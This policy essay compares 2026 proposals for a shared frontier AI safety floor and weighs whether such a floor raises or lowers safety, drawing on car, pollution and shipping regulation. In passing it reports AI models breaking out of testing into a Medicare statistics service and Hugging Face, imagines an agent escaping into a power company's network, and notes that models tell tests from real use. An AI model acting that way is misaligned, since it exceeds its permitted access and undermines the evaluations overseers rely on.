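Some body would need to adopt the shared triggers that Anterola and colleagues drafted, and replace them as models improve. In 2026, governments and companies proposed at least seven candidates for this kind of job. The candidates differ in their membership, the minimum they would set and whether anyone could check it. Sponsors have mostly favoured the forum where they would have the most influence, as states do when they choose between standards bodies.

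### The safety institutes and OpenAI's plan

The AI safety institutes have a good technical claim to set the floor, because they already run the kind of tests that a threshold would depend on. China is not among the members of their international network listed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which are the UK, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office.

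Even if AI safety institutes agree on a test, they can't require companies to pass it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief, argues that most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff before they could write standards together. Their governments would decide whether to grant these.

OpenAI set out its own plan on 21 September, two days before its chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to address the UN Security Council. The plan, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, calls for a mechanism to connect national and international standards for frontier AI, along with common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. OpenAI wants the United States to lead. Curi (2026) reports in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address* that safety institutes around the world would work through the American one, the Center for AI Standards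 and Innovation. The standards would cover recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems, according to *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026).

The most practical part of OpenAI's proposal is probably that every country should classify incidents in the same way, whether they happen in testing or in real use. The two can overlap. One of OpenAI's own tests became a real intrusion in June 2026, when a model in an internal training and evaluation exercise got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government didn't hear about the intrusion until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown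 after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A shared rule that developers must tell a government within, say, three days of a model entering its systems would have required OpenAI to notify Australia in June.

OpenAI's preferred forum changed during 2026. In May it supported a US-led global body with China as a member (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, 2026). On 1 July Altman proposed a US-led forum that would share the technology with countries and companies that follow its rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). By mid-September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring an industry body modelled on a US financial regulator that oversees brokers (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). OpenAI also promised to work on industry standards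 "with or without government support".

These plans are compatible, and a company that expects governments to be slow has reason to try several. But each puts either the United States or the companies in charge, which suits an American company. A better argument for American leadership is that the US government has legal power over most of the developers a frontier floor would cover. It would have to be willing to use that power, though, and so far it has rejected global governance of AI.

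OpenAI's latest proposal looks more like a floor. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, starting with how well people can monitor the model. One way to tell when a model reaches a limit would be to measure its perplexity, which reflects how well it predicts text. OpenAI has left open where the limits would be and what a developer would have to do to pass.

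### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have focused on a narrower minimum, in which each government warns the other after a serious incident. In May, President Trump and President Xi agreed to launch talks on AI (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). The weekend before the two leaders' next summit, in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed how each country would notify the other when an incident became a national security risk, according to Curi. After the summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

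The U.S. and Chinese announcements are nearly identical, except that the White House text is about "super intelligence" and the Chinese one is about AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the new term, Trump's preferred name for AI. Most people use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so an official could read the American text as leaving out today's models, though the difference may be harmless.

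Even a duty to warn needs a threshold, but by 17 November neither government had publicly said which incidents count, who would staff the channel, or what a government should do after receiving an alert, according to EconoTimes. It also reports Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

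Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters the network of a Chinese power company. The Chinese engineers see an intrusion coming from American servers. A call within the hour explaining that it was an accident could stop their government from treating it as sabotage, but the government might not believe the call, since a country that really was attacking would say the same thing. The call would be easier to believe if the two sides had agreed beforehand on what evidence to send, such as the agent's activity logs.

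A warning rule is still easier to agree on than a capability threshold. It applies after an event has happened, so nobody has to predict anything, and neither country has to reveal what its best model can do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. The main weakness is that a channel between Washington and Beijing covers only those two countries, so it would not have helped Australia in June.

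Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary of the September agreement hadn't mentioned testing. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent reported an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

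That goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weak requirement, because an officer who approves a list of forty targets in ten seconds meets it.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. This would be a big change for Trump, who said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But a phrase in one report is weak evidence of such a change, especially since Bessent's account the next day was much narrower.

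### The divide over global rules

While the two governments arranged these talks, they moved further apart on rules for everyone else. Brookings titled its briefing for a July dialogue *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). American negotiators took a position similar to Trump's at the ITU conference that month.

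The United States tightened its export restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the strains on US-China relations. Asia Times (2026) describes a common view in China that such curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

China and the US, however, have more contact than they did a year ago. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs at the September summit, but reported that some experts valued the working groups because they could stop problems from escalating. The two governments also agreed to strengthen crisis communications between their militaries.

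Experts from the two sides may be closer to agreement than their governments are. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-hosted organisation. Researchers at Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Cambridge led the work, and contributors included Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the British Standards Institution. The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, with thresholds set in advance, where risks could be widespread and hard to reverse. The American companies' own policies are similar. The report doesn't represent any government's position, but it suggests that the dispute is more about who gets to make rules than about what the dangers are.

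### Forums open to every country

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Its two co-leads on safety, a Costa Rican minister and the head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, report that 170 countries found some common ground on mechanisms for governing AI (Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, 2026, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*). An independent scientific panel also presented its first assessment of the evidence.

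Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want more than the meeting produced. They think developers should release new systems only after independent testing against agreed capability thresholds, and should publish their safety protocols. As an immediate step, they want the UN to write a common reference baseline, drawing on existing documents including the OECD's AI Principles, the G7's Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and ISO standards.

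Assembling a baseline from existing texts would be quick, and it would help a government with few experts see what others require. But neither the OECD's Principles nor the Seoul commitments set any levels, so the baseline would be nearly as vague unless the UN added the thresholds that its co-leads want. If it did, every government with a serious objection would try to influence the numbers.

The co-leads also propose a formal way for the scientific panel's findings to reach the negotiators before the next session in May 2027, and a trust fund to pay for poorer countries to take part. The fund may matter a good deal, because a right to speak is of little use to a country that can't afford to send anyone.

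China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, likely to be based in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised sharing the benefits of AI and helping developing countries build capacity, so setting a safety threshold would add to its purpose. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai this July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. These countries seem the most likely members, though a partnership is a much smaller commitment than joining an organisation that can make rules.

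China benefits from its proposal even if the organisation never sets a standard, because a government that has accepted Chinese models, training and computing equipment has a practical reason to follow Chinese safety rules too. Altman's July proposal uses the same incentive with American technology.

### Britain and the countries in between

In September, about twenty countries that belong to neither camp issued a statement on control of AI, without the United States or China. The statement is a useful record of who agrees, but its signatories have little direct power over the developers it concerns.

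Britain wants to include both the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out Andy Burnham's plan on 30 November. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 is unusually well suited to frontier AI because its members include both countries, the EU and the African Union. But it works by consensus, so Britain needs the agreement of the American government, which has just repeated its opposition to global rules.

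Britain's position is also weaker than the EU's was in the Council of Europe negotiations, when the AI Act was about to become law. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the Compact is weak, Britain won't have a stricter law of its own to rely on.

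The seven proposals compare as follows in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who is in | Minimum it would set | Who could check it | What governments have agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of safety institutes | The United States, the EU and their allies, without China | Shared tests, and possibly thresholds | The institutes, if companies give them access | To cooperate on testing |
| OpenAI's US-led standards | The United States and other countries with safety institutes; China's place is unclear | Technical standards, common measurements and incident reports | The same institutes | Nothing yet |
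| US-China talks | Two countries | Warnings about serious incidents | Nobody | A dialogue and an incident channel, and, by Bessent's account, human involvement in military decisions |
| UN Global Dialogue | 170 countries took part in July | A common baseline, if the co-leads get their way | Nobody so far | To keep talking, with the next session in May 2027 |
| China's cooperation organisation | 28 partner countries are the likeliest members | No threshold so far | Nobody so far | Partnerships with China |
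| September statement | About 20 countries, without the United States or China | A shared position on control of AI | Nobody | The statement itself |
| Manchester Compact | The G20, if Britain succeeds | Human oversight, disclosure and independent checks | Independent checkers, whom nobody has chosen yet | Nothing yet |

### Checking and rewards

Most of these proposals don't provide for anyone to check compliance, and many governments couldn't supply the information a checker would need. The World Internet Conference report assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

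Belfield's 2024 paper describes how checking might work in practice. Companies would notify their government before a very large training run, and auditors would receive reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. An auditor could also send a coded question to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, not what it was doing. An international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear sites, would check that each country's system worked.

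In Belfield's scheme, countries would join because only those with approved systems could import the most advanced chips. Such a rule might be enforceable because many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies, whereas Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers of each controlled item of nuclear equipment.

The scheme has become harder to apply since 2024. Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger training runs, and says the case would be much weaker otherwise, but developers now get more of their gains after the initial training. The reward has also lost value for China, because the United States is restricting China's chip imports whatever safety rules China adopts. Washington would have to relax those restrictions in return for inspections, and it has shown little sign of wanting to.

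Altman's version, which offers access to advanced models, has a similar problem. A country that dislikes the rules of a US-led forum can instead download a Chinese model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, if it accepts being some months behind.

### A strict few or everyone

The 2024 policy brief on safety institutes rates three possible memberships for responsiveness (how quickly the group can write and revise standards), legitimacy (whether others will trust them) and expertise.

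| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | An example of what suits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The broad membership of the ISO and IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside |

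The ratings are the brief's own judgements, and some are debatable. The table rates the small group's legitimacy as "low", but the text says only that leaving countries out might "slightly decrease" it. The brief also predicts that the Seoul signatories will agree on thresholds because they have similar values and a similar appetite for risk. That was more plausible in 2024, before the United States turned against global governance. But the middle row has held up well, since two years later the United States and China chose an arrangement for incidents.

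A larger group covers more developers but usually has to settle for a weaker rule. How to weigh coverage against strictness depends on the danger. Suppose, for example, that there are ten frontier developers, six in the United States, three in China and one in Europe. Each group can agree on a floor of a certain strictness, rated from 0 to 10, and developers outside the group follow no rule.

| Group | Strictness of its floor | Developers covered | Average across all ten | Least strict developer |
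|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty countries, including the European developer's | 8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The United States and its allies | 6 | 7 | 4.2 | 0 |
| The United States, its allies and China | 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Every country | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

If harm builds up gradually from many models, as with fraud, average strictness matters most and the American alliance does best. If a single careless developer could enable a pandemic, the least strict developer matters most, and the group with China does much better even though its floor is only half as strict as the alliance's.

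The twenty countries have the strictest rule but achieve almost nothing, because they have only one developer. A worldwide agreement does worse than the group with China on both measures. It would have an advantage later if a new developer started in a country outside every smaller group, or if an existing developer moved there to avoid the rules.

The alliance's position also depends on how far ahead it is. If developers outside it are six months behind, its floor gives defenders about that long to prepare before a less careful company has the same capability. Companies can fix software flaws in that time, but the delay helps much less against biological weapons because new vaccines and better ventilation take longer.

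Countries can join more than one group, according to the brief. The alliance could keep its floor of 6 while joining a wider agreement with China at 3. Seven developers would then follow a rule of 6 and three a rule of 3, for an average of 5.1 and a minimum of 3. That average is higher than any in the table, and the minimum equals the highest there. This works only if the wider agreement sets a floor, because a ceiling would pull the alliance down to 3.

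Looking for a single forum is probably a mistake. The safety institutes could develop tests and thresholds, the United States and China could agree on a lower minimum, and the UN or ISO could later spread whatever works. The brief suggests such a route, with the small group submitting its standards to the ISO and IEC committee. Committee members would vote on the text and could weaken it, but the countries that wrote it could keep the original.

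The middle piece depends most on Washington and Beijing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida. Agreeing on which incidents each country must report would be a modest next step, and would set a threshold for their channel, which has none.

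## Whether a shared floor raises or lowers safety at the frontier

A common minimum would not necessarily make frontier AI safer, though the governments and companies behind the 2026 proposals mostly assume it would. It can raise careless developers' standards, but it can also give careful ones a reason to do less, and both have happened in other industries.

### Why one company's safeguards achieve less alone

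Suppose two companies offer equally capable models to the public, and 100 criminals want help with an attack. The first company's filters stop 95% of them, while the second has no filters. If every criminal tries both models, all 100 get help despite the first company's filters. If the second company adds equally good filters, and the two sets fail independently, only about ten get help.

Real criminals are less persistent than in this example, so one company's filters stop some attacks. But the example shows why developers call safety a collective action problem, in which they all gain if they all act but each loses by acting alone. Google DeepMind wrote in its September 2025 framework that its measures would work for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", a passage that Anterola and colleagues quote.

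Safeguards also use a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring samples every token its most capable models process and adds roughly 20% to the computing power they need. A rival that skipped the monitoring could do about 20% more training on the same chips.

The cost of security depends partly on who else has agreed to the rules. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends protection against the strongest attackers who are outside any credible safety regime, so companies inside it wouldn't have to guard against theft by one another. In principle, each new member makes the rules cheaper for the rest to follow, though I doubt any intelligence service would stop stealing models because its country had signed.

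The argument is weaker for accidents inside a company. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Better monitoring at OpenAI would have helped regardless of what its rivals were doing.

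A shared floor would probably change the most at developers that have no safety policy. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A company without a policy could adopt the floor's threshold and test without hiring people to design them. But someone would have to enforce the floor, and a company that has avoided voluntary commitments won't welcome a compulsory one.

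### The clauses on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements" in such a case, but the full text is narrower. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival did and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

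The last condition, that a developer stay more protective than its competitor, still allows a large drop in safeguards. Suppose three developers' safeguards rate 8, 7 and 2 out of 10, and the two careful developers both have a clause like OpenAI's. Each could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the third. A floor of 5 would bring the careless developer up to 5 and stop the other two from going below 6. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

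The clause is still in the published framework, which OpenAI described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach. In August the company said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building, so the clause may change.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It won't promise to follow those recommendations on its own. In its first policy, from 2023, it had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI explains. But earlier versions of the policy already allowed Anthropic to revise important commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones, so the old promise was less firm than many readers assumed.

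The July 2026 version keeps this approach. It also contains three commitments that depend on competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it has a significant lead |
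| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

None of these requires a delay if several companies reach that level at about the same time and one of them is careless, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, but it doesn't promise to. A demanding floor that every competitor met would put Anthropic in the second situation, where it has promised to delay.

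Both companies' clauses also depend on information about rivals. OpenAI has to confirm what another company did, and Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in. A common trigger and a shared test could give both companies that information.

I think these clauses are good evidence that executives expect competitive pressure, and weaker evidence that it has already lowered safety. Anthropic wrote in July that the situation it feared, where a careful company pauses while others race ahead, had not yet arisen. Companies also benefit from arguing that competition lowers safety, because it shifts some of the blame for a weak safeguard onto their rivals.

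OpenAI has also shown that a company can slow down alone. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after the model escaped. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors because of the pause, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. But OpenAI paused only after a serious incident, and supporters of a floor do not want to wait for another.

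### How a floor could lower safety

American car law shows how courts can turn a minimum standard into a ceiling. A 1984 federal rule phased in airbags and automatic seat belts, starting with 10% of each maker's 1987 cars. Alexis Geier, who was injured in a 1987 Honda without an airbag, sued the company, arguing that a careful maker would have fitted one. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected her claim by five votes to four, despite a provision in the law that meeting a federal standard doesn't exempt a carmaker from liability. The majority held that a duty to fit airbags would have conflicted with the government's aim of gradually introducing a mix of devices.

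In 2011 the same court allowed a claim against Mazda over a lap-only seat belt. The regulator had again left carmakers a choice, but this time mainly because of cost. So whether the minimum protected the maker depended on why the regulator had set it there. An AI floor should therefore state that it doesn't limit stricter duties, and its drafters should record why they left anything out.

Other countries can add pressure through mutual recognition or the WTO rule that governments should base product rules on international standards. Pressure can also arise inside a company without any law. The proposed common floor for automated AI research is looser than Anthropic's own threshold, so a manager who wanted to relax that threshold could point out that the company would still meet the industry standard. Anterola and colleagues explicitly allow stricter thresholds, but this doesn't give companies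 a reason to keep them.

Companies can also use a weak floor to deflect criticism. A company that meets it can answer questions about a dangerous product by pointing to its certificate, and a busy journalist or minister may not ask further. Supporters of a floor can reply that companies already point to their own policies in the same way, and that outsiders find those policies harder to compare. A floor that required companies to publish their test results would make criticism harder to deflect than either a weak floor or company policies.

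Delay is a more serious problem. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. If ISO had started a standard when the first of those five came out, it would finish in August 2027 on its shortest timetable. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If that length tripled every year, it would reach thirteen and a half hours by the end of a 36-month ISO project. Progress has since been faster, and models now often finish tasks that take a person a day or more.

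The harm an outdated text does depends on which part is outdated. If the trigger is too low, every new frontier model crosses it and every developer has duties, which is expensive but fairly safe. If the list of required safeguards is too old, a developer can comply by using measures that attackers already know how to defeat. Negotiators could therefore leave the trigger alone for a few years, despite any requests to raise it, but they would have to keep updating the safeguards.

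Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. This seems right to me, and it favours floors that governments can revise.

Floors also take up the time of people who could be doing safety work. Few people can design a good test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and any of them who spends a month wording a standard isn't testing models that month. Anthropic had a similar problem with its own rules, and in October 2024 it changed the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter one pushed its teams to run frequent tests rather than thorough ones. A shared floor could make this worse if each country adds its own reports, or better if one good test replaces ten companies' separate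 versions.

### Pollution rules in 24 countries

The same worry, that competition pushes standards down and common rules keep them low, has a longer history in environmental regulation. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, studied 40 policies in 21 European countries, the United States, Japan and Mexico at ten-year intervals from 1970 to 2000.

The study compared each country with every other, 276 pairs in all, on whether both had a given policy, whether they used the same kind of instrument, and how similar their limits were. It then tested three explanations for pairs becoming more alike: international harmonisation, such as binding EU law; communication, where officials meet in international organisations and copy one another; and competition between countries that trade heavily.

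The countries' policies became much more alike. Harmonisation explained most of the change and communication explained a considerable part, while competition seemed to play no role. Convergence alone doesn't show whether limits became stricter or laxer, but related work by the same researchers found that they mostly became stricter.

European law on lead in petrol made the laxer countries improve, but it also stopped the strictest, West Germany, from going further until the others agreed. A 1978 directive allowed at most 0.40 grams of lead per litre from 1981. Countries could set a lower limit, but not one below 0.15, which West Germany had already reached in 1976.

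The study is encouraging about floors, but I think only part of it applies to frontier AI. Many of the country pairs were in the EU or preparing to join it, and the EU can take a government to court. No global body can do that for AI. Pollution also does much of its damage near the source, so a country that sets a strict limit gets much of the benefit. A country with a frontier AI developer collects the profits and taxes but shares the danger with everyone else, so it has more reason to be lax than a country with a polluted river.

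The result on communication probably applies better to AI. Officials copied one another's rules without any obligation because they met and compared them. The network of safety institutes lets AI officials do the same, so the tests they share could spread before any treaty requires them.

### Ships, flags and port inspections

Shipping had a worse start. A ship follows the law of the country where it is registered, called its flag state, which the owner can usually choose. Panama, Liberia and others used low taxes, cheap crews and light supervision to attract owners. About 70% of the world's merchant tonnage is now registered outside the owner's country. International safety conventions existed throughout, but flag states were mainly responsible for enforcing them, and strict ones lost registrations.

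In March 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Fourteen European maritime authorities responded in 1982 with the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, under which each aimed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports. Inspectors could hold a dangerous ship until the owner repaired it, and each day of delay cost the owner money. They applied the international conventions even to ships registered in countries that hadn't joined them, so owners could no longer avoid the rules by registering there.

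The authorities later published how each flag's ships performed and inspected ships from the worst flags more often, which made it expensive to register a ship under a lax flag. The share of inspections that ended in detention fell from nearly one in ten in 2000 to about one in 30 in the mid-2010s, and has since risen to about one in 25. Liberia has spent years on the list of best performers. The inspections don't explain all of the improvement, since owners also bought newer ships, and in 2011 the ports changed how they choose which ships to inspect.

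In *Flagging Standards*, DeSombre (2006) called the overall result in shipping a race to the middle. Flags such as Liberia's improved, but some traditional maritime countries loosened their terms to keep shipowners. Norway and Denmark, for example, opened second registers in the late 1980s that let owners hire foreign crews at lower wages. Roughly speaking, standards rose where ports checked them and fell elsewhere.

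A frontier developer can't change its nationality as easily as a ship can, but a careless one could still be based in a country with lax rules and sell everywhere. Governments can control access to their markets, much as they control access to their ports. They can keep a model off app stores, out of public contracts and away from large cloud companies' customers, and they can test it before allowing it in, wherever the developer is based. A large market such as the EU could do this without waiting for a treaty.

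The comparison fails in two ways. First, a ship has to enter a port to unload, but anyone can download an open model, and criminals don't need an approved app store. Hundreds of old tankers already carry sanctioned oil without needing strict ports, many of them under doubtful flags and with poor insurance. Second, port inspection only covers ships that arrive. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing, so no importing country could have inspected it.

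### Measurement first, with numbers in an annex

Under a middle position, countries would first agree on how to measure models and report incidents, as OpenAI proposed in September. The threshold levels would go into an annex that members can amend quickly, and the main text would protect each country's right to be stricter.

Shipping shows how much the amendment rule matters. Under the 1960 safety convention, a change needed acceptance by two-thirds of the member countries. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none took effect. The 1974 convention reversed the rule for most technical changes, which now take effect on a set date unless more than a third of members, or members with half the world's merchant tonnage, object. The convention has changed many times since, but an amendment still usually takes at least eighteen months, which is too slow for AI safeguards.

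Governments tightened the ozone treaty quickly. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved the date to 1996. The treaty lets members tighten such limits by vote without ratifying them again. But chemical companies were developing substitutes by then, and nobody has a substitute that does the work of a frontier model without the danger.

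A country's right to set rules stricter than the shared floor can help other countries too. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill, the United States required new oil tankers to have double hulls. Other maritime countries agreed on a similar rule in 1992, because American ports were too important to ignore. A commenter on *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, an older post in favour of AI standards, said that some national energy efficiency standards had also become international ones. If the United States had first promised to accept any tanker that met the common rule, it couldn't have imposed the stricter rule that other countries followed.

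If the floor starts by requiring only measurement, a company can get an alarming result and release the model anyway. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a shared test could give every company the same false reassurance. Governments would need several tests, some of them secret. If the annex is easy to amend, companies will ask to loosen it whenever their models reach a limit. One answer would be to let a simple majority tighten a limit but require a much larger majority to relax it.

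Even agreement among the companies would be difficult. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes Sam Altman taking employees through three proposals the industry has discussed, and predicts trouble getting every frontier developer to accept a common approach. Developers would probably accept measuring and reporting most readily, because neither forces anyone to stop.

### Where the sides really differ

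Few people on either side want a weak worldwide rule that forbids stricter ones, and few object to companies using the same tests. They disagree more about what companies would do without a floor. Supporters expect safeguards to erode as competition increases, and can point to the two companies' clauses on rivals. Critics expect lawsuits, customers and employees to keep pressing companies to maintain their safeguards. It would be weak evidence for the critics if OpenAI's rewritten framework dropped its clause on rivals, and much stronger evidence for the supporters if any company publicly lowered its safeguards and blamed a competitor.

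People also disagree about whether a shared floor could be enforced. Those who think large markets will turn away models that fail the test can expect developers to comply, as shipowners did when ports turned away substandard ships. Others think governments won't risk losing the best models or can't stop downloads, so they expect a floor to bind only the companies that would have behaved well anyway. Nobody has yet tried turning away a leading model for failing such a test.

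The deepest disagreement is about which developers are most dangerous. If the main threat is a careless company some months behind the leaders, even a low floor is worth having, and it should cover as many countries as possible. If the main threat is the leaders, whose models reach each new capability first, a floor they already exceed adds almost nothing, and the risk that it becomes a ceiling matters much more. It is reasonable to fear both, but addressing both would require a low floor for everyone and a much higher one for the few leading companies.
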